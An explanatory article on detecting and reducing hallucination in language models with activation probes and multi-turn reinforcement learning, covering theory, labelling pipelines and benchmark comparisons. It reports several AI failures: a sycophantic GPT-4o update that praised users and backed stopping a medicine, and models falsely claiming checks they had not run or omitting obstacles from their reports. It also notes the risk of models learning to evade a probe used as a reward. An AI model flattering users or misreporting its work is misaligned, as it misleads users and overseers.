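# Probing classifiers and multi-turn reinforcement learning for reducing hallucination in language models

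## What hallucination is, and what the two tools do about it

A language model is a program that continues text, and it sometimes produces fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. These include invented court cases and book titles, and smaller errors such as a wrong date in an otherwise sound biography. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and, following earlier surveys, sorts them by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. A broader usage also includes unsupported statements, whether or not the model's internals show any sign of doubt.

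One tool for reducing hallucination is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether a statement is false. The other, multi-turn reinforcement learning, trains the model itself on whole conversations or chains of actions, with a score that falls when the model guesses or misleads. A developer can combine the two by making the probe's estimate part of the score, but the model may then learn to make false statements that the probe misses.

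### Three routes to a false statement

The simplest cause of hallucination is that the model does not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model had no date to retrieve and picked plausible ones.

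A model can also represent a fact but write something else. Suppose a prompt contains a quiz in which every earlier answer is wrong. Because the model is built to continue text, it may well follow the pattern and give Sydney as the capital of Australia, even though it answers Canberra when asked directly. In a similar test, Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) prompted models towards incorrect answers, and a method that used only the models' internal numbers still identified the correct ones with high accuracy.

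A model can also learn to mislead because training rewards it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after users posted screenshots of it praising whatever they wrote. One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had backed a decision to stop taking a medicine. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had given heavy weight to immediate ratings such as the thumbs-up, and that the model had drifted towards supportive but insincere answers. OpenAI made this diagnosis after the event, without a controlled experiment, but the mechanism is easy to follow. People rate agreement highly, training strengthens whatever they rate highly, and a false reassurance can get the same thumbs-up as a true one.

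The remedy depends on what caused the error. If the model doesn't store a person's birthday, a probe can't recover it. The probe can at most find a sign of uncertainty, and the model's best course is to look the date up or abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying it does not know. A probe is most useful when the model represents the right answer but writes a wrong one, such as representing Canberra as Australia's capital but writing Sydney. If misleading answers earn reward, a probe may still flag a false sentence, but the incentive remains until someone changes the reward. Nobody can reliably identify the cause from the text alone, because a wrong date looks the same whatever produced it.

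### Why training leaves the guessing in place

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and is often also meant to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues explain separately why errors remain after each stage.

For pretraining they turn the writing of text into a yes-or-no question. Take all plausible strings of text and divide them into a valid set V and an error set E. A base model gives every string a probability, so it can double as a classifier: count a string as valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. Now test that classifier on an even mix of valid strings and random errors, and call its misclassification rate err_iiv, for "is it valid". The share of errors in the model's own output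 then obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to the strings it counts as valid with their true frequency. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Where the training text never gives the birthday, there is no pattern to help the classifier, so it does about as well as chance and err_iiv approaches one half. The lower bound on errors then approaches 1. A related result is easier to apply. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. These results assume that the training text has no mistakes, so training on real text should lead to more errors.

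A model can avoid hallucination despite the theorem by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be useless as a model of language. Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain at the right moments, and the second half of the argument concerns why it mostly has not. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average (1/365 for a random guess at a birthday), while abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

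OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the paper in September 2025, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

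Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to include such a penalty and state it in the question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident. It would gain one point for a right answer, lose t/(1−t) points for a wrong one, and score zero for abstaining. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1−p) · t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

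This half of the argument is less secure than the theorem. The arithmetic of guessing is sound, but a benchmark is not itself a training signal, so the argument depends on developers optimising for leaderboards, which they probably do to some degree. Post-training has also reduced some hallucinations, as the paper acknowledges, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### How often current models still err

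In its documents from autumn 2026, OpenAI compares models more readily than it gives error rates. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the flagship model OpenAI released in September, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counted how often a model's answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both counts. The rates appear only in a chart, and OpenAI warns against reading them as rates for everyday use, which should be much lower because the test conversations are especially error-prone.

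The cheaper models in the series improved too. GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on the same kind of conversation, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). Later updates can undo some of this improvement. On 29 October OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free tier, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI again published the error rates only as a chart.

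OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an internal hallucination benchmark on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. Astra's score is a poor basis for estimating how often the model is wrong. The benchmark probably measures false claims the models make about their own capabilities, not errors about the world, because the same post describes Astra as three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the gap between the two scores. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of items. Astra's reported score also changed from 4.2% to 2% and back, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

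False reports by a model about its own work are a separate problem, which OpenAI also tests for. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra, for instance by claiming checks that it had not run. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI ran both comparisons at maximum reasoning effort and without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. However, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the November models, quotes OpenAI's finding that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. This could be misleading behaviour that earns reward, but the finding does not identify a cause.

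### What a probe reads

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It computes a list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers using the tokens that came before. The numbers at a given layer are the token's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

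The text that comes out reflects only a little of what the activations contain. A probe is a way to look for the rest. Write h for the activations at one layer, taken for instance at the last token of a claim. A linear probe computes

probability that the claim is false = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples already labeled true or false, without changing the language model. For Llama 3.1 8B, such a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers against the model's eight billion, so it adds almost no computation to running the model. A probe this small can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in an accessible form.

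Probing predates chatbots. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and found that the classifiers could tell image categories apart more easily at deeper layers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues used probing to tell true statements from false ones without labels. They searched the activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values, as they logically should. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, this method was more accurate than the models' own answers by 4% on average.

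In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify labelled sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. Its accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) claimed that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly, so that a single direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones. By shifting activations along that direction, they got a model to treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Critics have since questioned whether such probes detect truth or something correlated with it.

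### Policy, rollout and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model in training is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far. One complete sample of its behaviour is a rollout. The reward is a number attached to the rollout, and it can come from a person, a program that checks the answer, a second language model acting as judge, or a probe. Training adjusts the policy's weights θ to raise the average reward,

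J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with rollouts τ drawn from the policy

A common method is to sample several rollouts from one prompt and compare each rollout's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

In the birthday example, suppose the policy produces eight rollouts, of which seven guess wrongly and one abstains. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, all eight rewards are equal and training does not make abstaining more likely. If one guess had happened to be right, training would have made guessing more likely. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, the average reward is −7/8. The abstention's reward of 0 is well above that, so training makes abstaining more likely, although the policy still does not learn the birthday.

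A rollout is one answer in single-turn training, but in multi-turn training it is a whole conversation, or a series of searches and other actions, in which later turns depend on earlier ones. This matters for hallucination because a false claim in the second turn may cause harm in the sixth, when the user relies on it or the model builds on it. A model can also ask a question or search before answering, and a reward for a single reply does not count the later benefits of doing so. The difficulty is that a single reward at the end covers many separate choices without showing which ones led to it.

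In practice, researchers first label statements as true or false, fit a probe to the model's activations, and test it on material unlike its training examples. They then decide what the model should do when the probe flags a statement, such as search or abstain. Using the probe's score, or a score for the whole conversation, as a training reward makes sense only after these steps. Finally, they check whether the model makes fewer false statements after training or whether those statements have only become harder to detect.

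## Building a probe that flags false statements

Fitting a probe takes little computation, so most of the work is labelling its training examples. For trivia questions, the labels come from an answer key. Long answers are harder to label because they mix true and false details, sometimes within one sentence, and one label for the whole answer would not show which details are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labelled such answers detail by detail and trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They used five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, because a probe needs access to a model's activations.

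### Collecting and labelling long answers

Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts. These often drew vague answers, so they built LongFact++, which is about ten times as large. Most of its prompts come from 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 questions on each. The rest ask for biographies, research summaries with references, or the facts of landmark US court cases. Less famous cases were of little use because the models often refused to discuss them, and a refusal contains almost nothing to label. Every prompt ended with a request for as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible.

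Each target model answered thousands of these prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, then identified the entities in the answers (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations). It searched for evidence on each one and labelled it as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. An entity also had to be correct in its context, so a real city such as Sydney would fail if an answer named it as the capital of Australia. Obeso and colleagues counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can be counted as a hallucination.

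The researchers chose entities, such as names and dates, because a probe needs labels for tokens. Earlier fact-checking systems rewrite an answer as a list of separate claims and check each one, which loses the link to the original words. An entity is a fixed stretch of text, called a span, so each of its tokens can take the span's label. Claude had to copy each span word for word, and the pipeline discarded any span that did not appear in the answer. This removes errors in which Claude objects to something the answer never mentioned, such as an investment.

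Some false statements contain no false entity. For example, a treaty, the US Senate and Senator Henry Jackson may all be real, while the claim that Jackson's opposition prevented the treaty's ratification is false. In such cases Claude tended to mark the whole phrase. Most spans were shorter, with a median of five tokens, and 90% had no more than 13.

### Training a probe on the tokens

The probe is the linear one introduced earlier, now applied to each token i to estimate the probability that it belongs to a hallucinated entity:

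p_i = sigmoid(w · h_i + b)

Obeso and colleagues read the activations about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Their example of a difficult span is "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be wrong. The calculation can be followed by hand for a hypothetical model with three activations per token instead of thousands, where training has so far reached w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −2.

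| Token | Activations h | w · h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | (0, 1, 0) | −3 | 0.05 |
| in | (0.5, 1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| 20 | (1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 02 | (1.5, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |

For the last token, the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 − 2 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is 0.88, so the probe flags the error. Whether training still changes the probe depends on the loss, the number that training minimizes.

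The usual loss for a yes-or-no label is binary cross-entropy (BCE). It equals −ln p when the label is 1 (hallucinated) and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0. All four tokens here take the label 1 from their span, so their losses are 3.05, 2.13, 1.31 and 0.13. Nearly all of the 6.62 total comes from "born", "in" and "20", which contain no error. Training on this loss would raise the scores of those three tokens, even though "born in" also comes before correct dates.

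A second loss avoids this by looking only at the highest score in the span. Here that is 0.88, and the loss is just 0.13. If the date had been correct, the label would have been 0 and the loss 2.13, and training would have pushed the highest score down. A false span thus needs one high-scoring token, while a true span needs low scores throughout. Obeso and colleagues combined the two losses:

L = (1 − ω) · Σ_i a_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i over the tokens in s)

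The first sum runs over all tokens i, the second runs over the labelled spans s, and y is the label. Tokens outside any span get the label 0 and greatly outnumber those inside one, so the factor a_i is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for the rest.

The factor ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, the highest-scoring token in a span may be arbitrary, so the per-token loss trains the probe on every token. Later, the span loss focuses the probe on the token that carries the error. In the example, one step on the span loss with a step size of 1 adds (1 − 0.88) × (1.5, 0, 1) to the weights and 0.12 to b. The weights become roughly (2.18, −1, 1.12), and the score of "02" rises from 0.88 to 0.92. The weight on the second activation, which is high for "born" and "in", does not change.

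Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, give a mathematical reason for taking the maximum over an answer's tokens instead of the average. Their detector judges a whole answer at once, and they assume that only s of its T tokens carry any evidence of an error. Averaging then dilutes the training signal. The squared size of the signal is larger with a maximum than with an average, by a factor that grows at least as fast as (T/s)². With two informative tokens in a 100-token answer, (T/s)² is 2,500. Real activations will not satisfy the assumption exactly, because other tokens carry some information.

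### What errors in the labels do to a probe

In one of their two main checks of Claude's labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person independently research 50 randomly chosen spans. The person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check covered only spans that Claude had marked, so it doesn't measure how many errors Claude missed.

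The other check used Wikipedia passages that a language model had rephrased, with 904 factual errors inserted at recorded places in 100 texts. The pipeline found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It may perform worse on ordinary answers, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

The overlooked errors probably do limited damage. Claude gave the right label to every span it marked that contained an inserted error, so the 175 errors it missed were all in text it had not marked. In training, such tokens count as ordinary text with the label 0 and a weight of 1 instead of 10, so a probe that flags them is penalized only slightly.

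Wrong flags are more serious. If one entity in five is false, then among 1,000 entities the pipeline would correctly flag about 161 of the 200 false ones and wrongly flag about 126 of the 800 true ones. This means 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong.

If the wrong flags fall at random, a probe can still learn to rank entities correctly, although it needs more examples. But its probabilities will be off. Even an entity that is certainly true has a 15.8% chance of being labeled "hallucinated", so a well-fitted probe will score it at about 0.16 instead of 0.

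Wrong flags do more harm when they follow a pattern, because the probe learns the pattern. Claude's instructions were to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to choose "insufficient information" when it could not confirm them. A probe trained on the results may partly detect obscurity rather than falsehood. More training data would not correct this, and testing on labels from the same pipeline would not reveal it.

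Repeating the annotation can reduce random noise in the labels. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs the same annotating model over each answer several times to get more consistent token labels. Repetition does not correct mistakes that the annotator makes every time.

### Probes compared with semantic entropy

A detector can also measure how uncertain the model is about its answer, without using the activations. The simplest measures use the model's next-token probabilities. Perplexity is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it wrote, and token entropy is high when it spread its probability over many possible tokens. Neither measure separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording, since a model that is certain the answer is Paris may still split its probability between "Paris"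 and "It's Paris".

Semantic entropy removes the differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled several answers to the same question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

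H = −Σ_c p(c) · ln p(c)

Answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group, so the entropy is 0. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would form three groups, with an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations. The method cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently, because a common misconception repeated in all ten samples also has a semantic entropy of 0.

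Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with all three measures. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false item a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The score of an entity is the highest score among its tokens, except for semantic entropy, which gives one score per entity. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on new LongFact prompts and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

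| Detector | AUC, long answers | False entities caught in long answers when 10% of true ones are flagged | AUC, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The adapters in the last row are small sets of extra weights inside the language model, which Obeso and colleagues trained together with the probe. Both probes are far ahead on long answers, but their lead is less certain on trivia. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy reached 0.94 on trivia and the linear probe 0.92, and token entropy needs no labels or training. The trivia test was also easier than everyday use, because it kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times.

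A probe with an AUC of 0.87 still raises many false alarms. If 200 of 1,000 entities are false, the linear probe at the setting in the table catches 129 of them but also flags 80 true ones, so about four in ten of its flags are wrong. Asking the model directly worked much less well. When Obeso and colleagues showed each model a sentence from its own long answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68.

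The labels for these tests came from the same pipeline as the training labels. In the earlier example, with one false entity in five and wrong flags at random, even a perfect detector would get an AUC of only about 0.78 against such labels, because 44% of the entities marked "hallucinated" would be true. The probes scored higher, so at least one of the example's assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps more than a fifth of the entities were false, or Claude made fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. The mistakes may also follow a pattern that the probes have learned, in which case part of the AUC measures agreement with Claude instead of truth. When Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 test answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, the AUC rose by about 0.01. This is evidence against errors specific to Claude Sonnet, but two models from the same company may well share a bias.

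The 0.71 score for semantic entropy probably understates how well the method can work on long text. Obeso and colleagues cut each answer off just before an entity, had the model continue it ten times, and grouped the continuations by meaning. But "She was born in" can be followed by a year or a town, and the entropy rises even if both are true, because they differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that resampled sentences tend to change the subject, so they broke biographies into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled the model's answers. This is a fairer test of what the model knows, but it takes many extra model calls per claim and is too slow to check an answer while the model writes it.

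Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy outperformed a trained probe on short answers. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, against 0.69 for a linear probe fitted in the standard way, by logistic regression on the model's final activations. Which method does better therefore depends on the text and on how carefully one builds the probe.

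Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, wanted to use semantic entropy without sampling several answers to every new question. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy, and divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups. They then trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from the model's activations on a single answer. This training requires no labels marking answers as true or false. The method works almost as well with activations from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

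They also checked whether the probe tracked the model's uncertainty. Giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate also fell, although the probe had not been trained on such passages. These probes transferred better to new sets of questions than probes trained on correctness, but were still less accurate than full sampling.

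On familiar questions, correctness labels seem to be worth the effort of collecting them. Fujikawa and Sato compared probes trained on correctness with probes trained on semantic entropy, using three models and four sets of questions, and the correctness probe scored higher in all twelve cases. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, for example, it scored 0.88 and the semantic entropy probe scored 0.82. A probe that predicts semantic entropy also tends to miss the errors that semantic entropy itself misses. If a model repeats a misconception consistently, the training label is "low entropy", and the probe learns not to flag it.

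### Linear or more complex probes

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can also respond to combinations, such as two activations both being high when neither matters alone. Researchers disagree about whether hallucination detection needs this ability.

Unlike the linear probe, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, the adapters that Obeso and colleagues used change the language model's own activations. They raised the AUC on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.85 to 0.89, but they also made the model worse. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judging model preferred its answers to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons. The researchers then added a penalty for changes in the model's next-token probabilities. With a suitable penalty, the MMLU score returned to 71.2% and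 the preference rate rose to 53%, while the AUC stayed at 0.89.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) make the strongest case for simple probes in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They used datasets that supply both a factual and a hallucinated answer, ran each answer through a model, and recorded the activations at the last token. They then subtracted the average activations of the factual answers from those of the hallucinated ones to get a single direction, the mean shift. Across three models and three datasets, scoring answers by their position along this direction alone gave an average AUC of 0.834. Logistic regression on all the activations, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952. The mean shift thus accounts for about three quarters of the logistic regression's advantage over guessing.

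The rest of the linear probe's advantage over the mean shift could come from canceling noise rather than from a second signal. Suppose that one activation equals the truth signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the signal, and a linear probe can do this subtraction, which the mean shift alone cannot. In practice, the probe must estimate from a limited number of examples how some 4,000 activations vary together, so it can easily mistake chance patterns for real ones. Penalizing large weights reduces this risk. Without the penalty, logistic regression reached only 0.928.

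Lee and colleagues also removed the mean shift from the activations, and the AUC fell to 0.499, which is no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing the shift gives the two groups the same average and leaves logistic regression nothing to fit. The comparison with a neural network is more informative. An MLP with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset, so it gained almost nothing from nonlinear combinations of activations.

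Two other studies found little advantage in using MLP probes instead of linear ones. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, also used supplied answers and compared the two types in twelve combinations of model and dataset, finding a difference of at most 0.01. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested probes on English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. MLP probes rarely did much better than linear ones, and in several cases with little training data they did much worse, probably because they had memorised the few examples of the rarer class.

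Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, argue the opposite. They probed Qwen2.5-7B, scoring individual tokens in long answers and using labels like those of Obeso and colleagues. On LongFact, their MLP probe had an AUC of 0.953 and their linear probe 0.902. The MLP also did better on trivia (0.922 to 0.834), but the linear probe did slightly better on medical questions (0.965 to 0.955).

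In Liang and Wang's table of results, the accuracy of every probe equals its AUC to four decimal places. The two measure different things, so one of the columns is almost certainly a mistake. Liang and Wang also trained the MLP with a four-part loss, and in describing the baselines they do not say whether they trained the linear probe with the same one. When they removed the part of the loss that concentrates on difficult tokens, the AUC fell by 0.37, several times the gap between the two probes on LongFact. Some or all of the MLP's lead could therefore come from the loss.

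Even if the figures are right, they do not contradict Lee and colleagues, because the tests differ in several ways. In the paired tests, a benchmark supplies the answer, the probe reads one token at the end, and the label covers the whole answer. In Liang and Wang's test, a language model wrote the text freely, the probe scores tokens throughout it, few entities are false, and the labels contain the annotator's mistakes. A probe for free text has to locate the error as well as recognise it, and an MLP might help with that.

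The most important difference is probably who wrote the answer. A model that reads "Sydney" in a supplied answer may represent it as a mistake, but a model that writes "Sydney" itself has usually given the word a fairly high probability. Lee and colleagues tested this with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The probe they trained on supplied answers scored 0.943 on other supplied answers. However, the mean shift computed from supplied answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, and it was almost at right angles to the mean shift computed from those answers. This was one model and one dataset, but it is a reason to test a probe built from ready-made pairs on a model's own writing before relying on it there. Linear probes can still work on such writing, since Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on it and reached 0.87.

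Supplied answers also distort the comparison with sampling methods. Aiersilan found that sampling methods scored between 0.43 and 0.54, roughly the same as guessing, while the probes scored above 0.9. Sampling methods do badly on this test because they measure how much the model's answers vary when the question is repeated, and don't use the supplied answer. "Canberra" and "Sydney" therefore get the same score when they are supplied as answers to the same question.

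The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice between a linear probe and an MLP. In tests by Lee and colleagues, logistic regression scored 0.918 on the last layer, 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.952 on the best layer, which differed from model to model. They could match the best layer without knowing it in advance by testing every layer on the training data and averaging the probes from the top five. Obeso and colleagues probed a layer near the end, but the best layer for supplied answers may not be the best for free text.

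A sensible first probe is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, trained on answers that the model itself has written. A more complex probe is worth using if it performs better when trained with the same answers, labels and loss. Some later work goes beyond linear probes. For example, *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses attention-based probes to supply a reward for training.

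## Testing a probe and acting on its warnings

A probe that does well on held-out examples from its own dataset may still fail in use. Before relying on one, a developer should test it on new topics, on longer and shorter answers, on text from other models, and on data where errors are rare. The probe should also beat a classifier that uses only the text, because otherwise there is little reason to read the activations.

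### New topics, lengths and tasks

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either long answers or short trivia answers, then tested each kind on both. On short answers, the probes trained on long text came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on short text. On long answers, the probes trained on short text stayed about 0.10 AUC behind those trained on long text, however many training examples they had. This is unfortunate because short answers are much cheaper to label. The gap probably arises because a trivia answer makes only one claim, so a probe trained on such answers never has to pick out an error among dozens of true details.

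A change of topic hurt the probes less. On HealthBench, a set of medical prompts not used to train the probes, the linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.87, the same as on general long answers, while semantic entropy fell to 0.60. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is a harder test because the solutions contain few names or dates to flag. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe reached 0.86, against 0.79 for semantic entropy, but on the 8-billion-parameter model semantic entropy scored slightly higher (0.852 against 0.845).

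Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found much worse transfer between tasks in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They trained a linear probe on two of three question sets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested it on the third, where its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.57, little better than guessing. Adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input improved the probe in eight of nine tests on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it clearly helped only with trivia, where the AUC rose to 0.63.

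Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, ran the broadest of these tests, with four models and ten datasets. Most of their probes stayed above 0.5 on datasets they had not trained on, but they rarely did better than using the lowest score that the model's output layer gave to any token of the answer, which requires no probe. The probes transferred mainly between tasks that need a similar skill, such as two sets of factual questions. Even these results overstate how useful the probes would be in practice, because Orgad and colleagues also gave credit to a probe that ranked answers backwards, and a user would not know to reverse it.

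Obeso and colleagues may have done better because their training text was broader. They trained on about 25,000 answers from five models, covering a wide range of topics, whereas Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two narrow sets with fixed answer formats. Neither study varied breadth alone, so this explanation is a guess.

The choice of which token to probe may also matter. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" at "Hartford" rather than at the end of the sentence. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. Obeso and colleagues took the highest score among all the tokens, which can find such a token wherever it appears.

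### Reading another model's text

Outsiders cannot probe a model if its developer keeps the activations private, but they can give its finished text to an open model and probe that model instead. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) call the open model an observer in *A Single Direction of Truth*.

A probe trained on one model can detect hallucinations in another model's text surprisingly well. Obeso and colleagues tested their probes with adapters, one for each of five models, on every model's answers. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text than on text from the probe's own model. Probes on larger models did better on all the models' answers. Mrykhin and Malykh likewise found that the best detector for a given model's answers was usually the largest model available, not the one that had written them.

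Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built a detector entirely on this idea. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six models wrote from supplied source texts, in which people had marked every unsupported statement. An observer model read the source, the question and the answer, and a linear probe used its activations, averaged over the answer's tokens, to predict whether the answer contained anything unsupported. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.88 and 0.89. Leaving one of the six models' answers out of the training data lowered the AUC by at most about 0.02. When the researchers asked the same observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the AUC was between 0.42 and 0.73, though they tried only one prompt.

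Transfer was again limited. On HaluEval, a different collection, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though RAGTruth contains summaries.

A probe on an observer model cannot detect uncertainty that was present only in the activations of the model that wrote the text. It must rely on the observer's own assessment of the claims or on features of the wording. Larger observers do better, which suggests that the observer's knowledge plays a part, although in the tests by Obeso and colleagues the larger models also had more trainable adapter weights.

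### What the text alone gives away

A longer answer is more likely to contain an unsupported statement. In RAGTruth, ranking answers by length alone gives an AUC of 0.664, so a probe could do fairly well by measuring length. To check this, Rathmayr and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by length and compared answers only within each group. The AUC of their best probe fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length accounts for little of its success.

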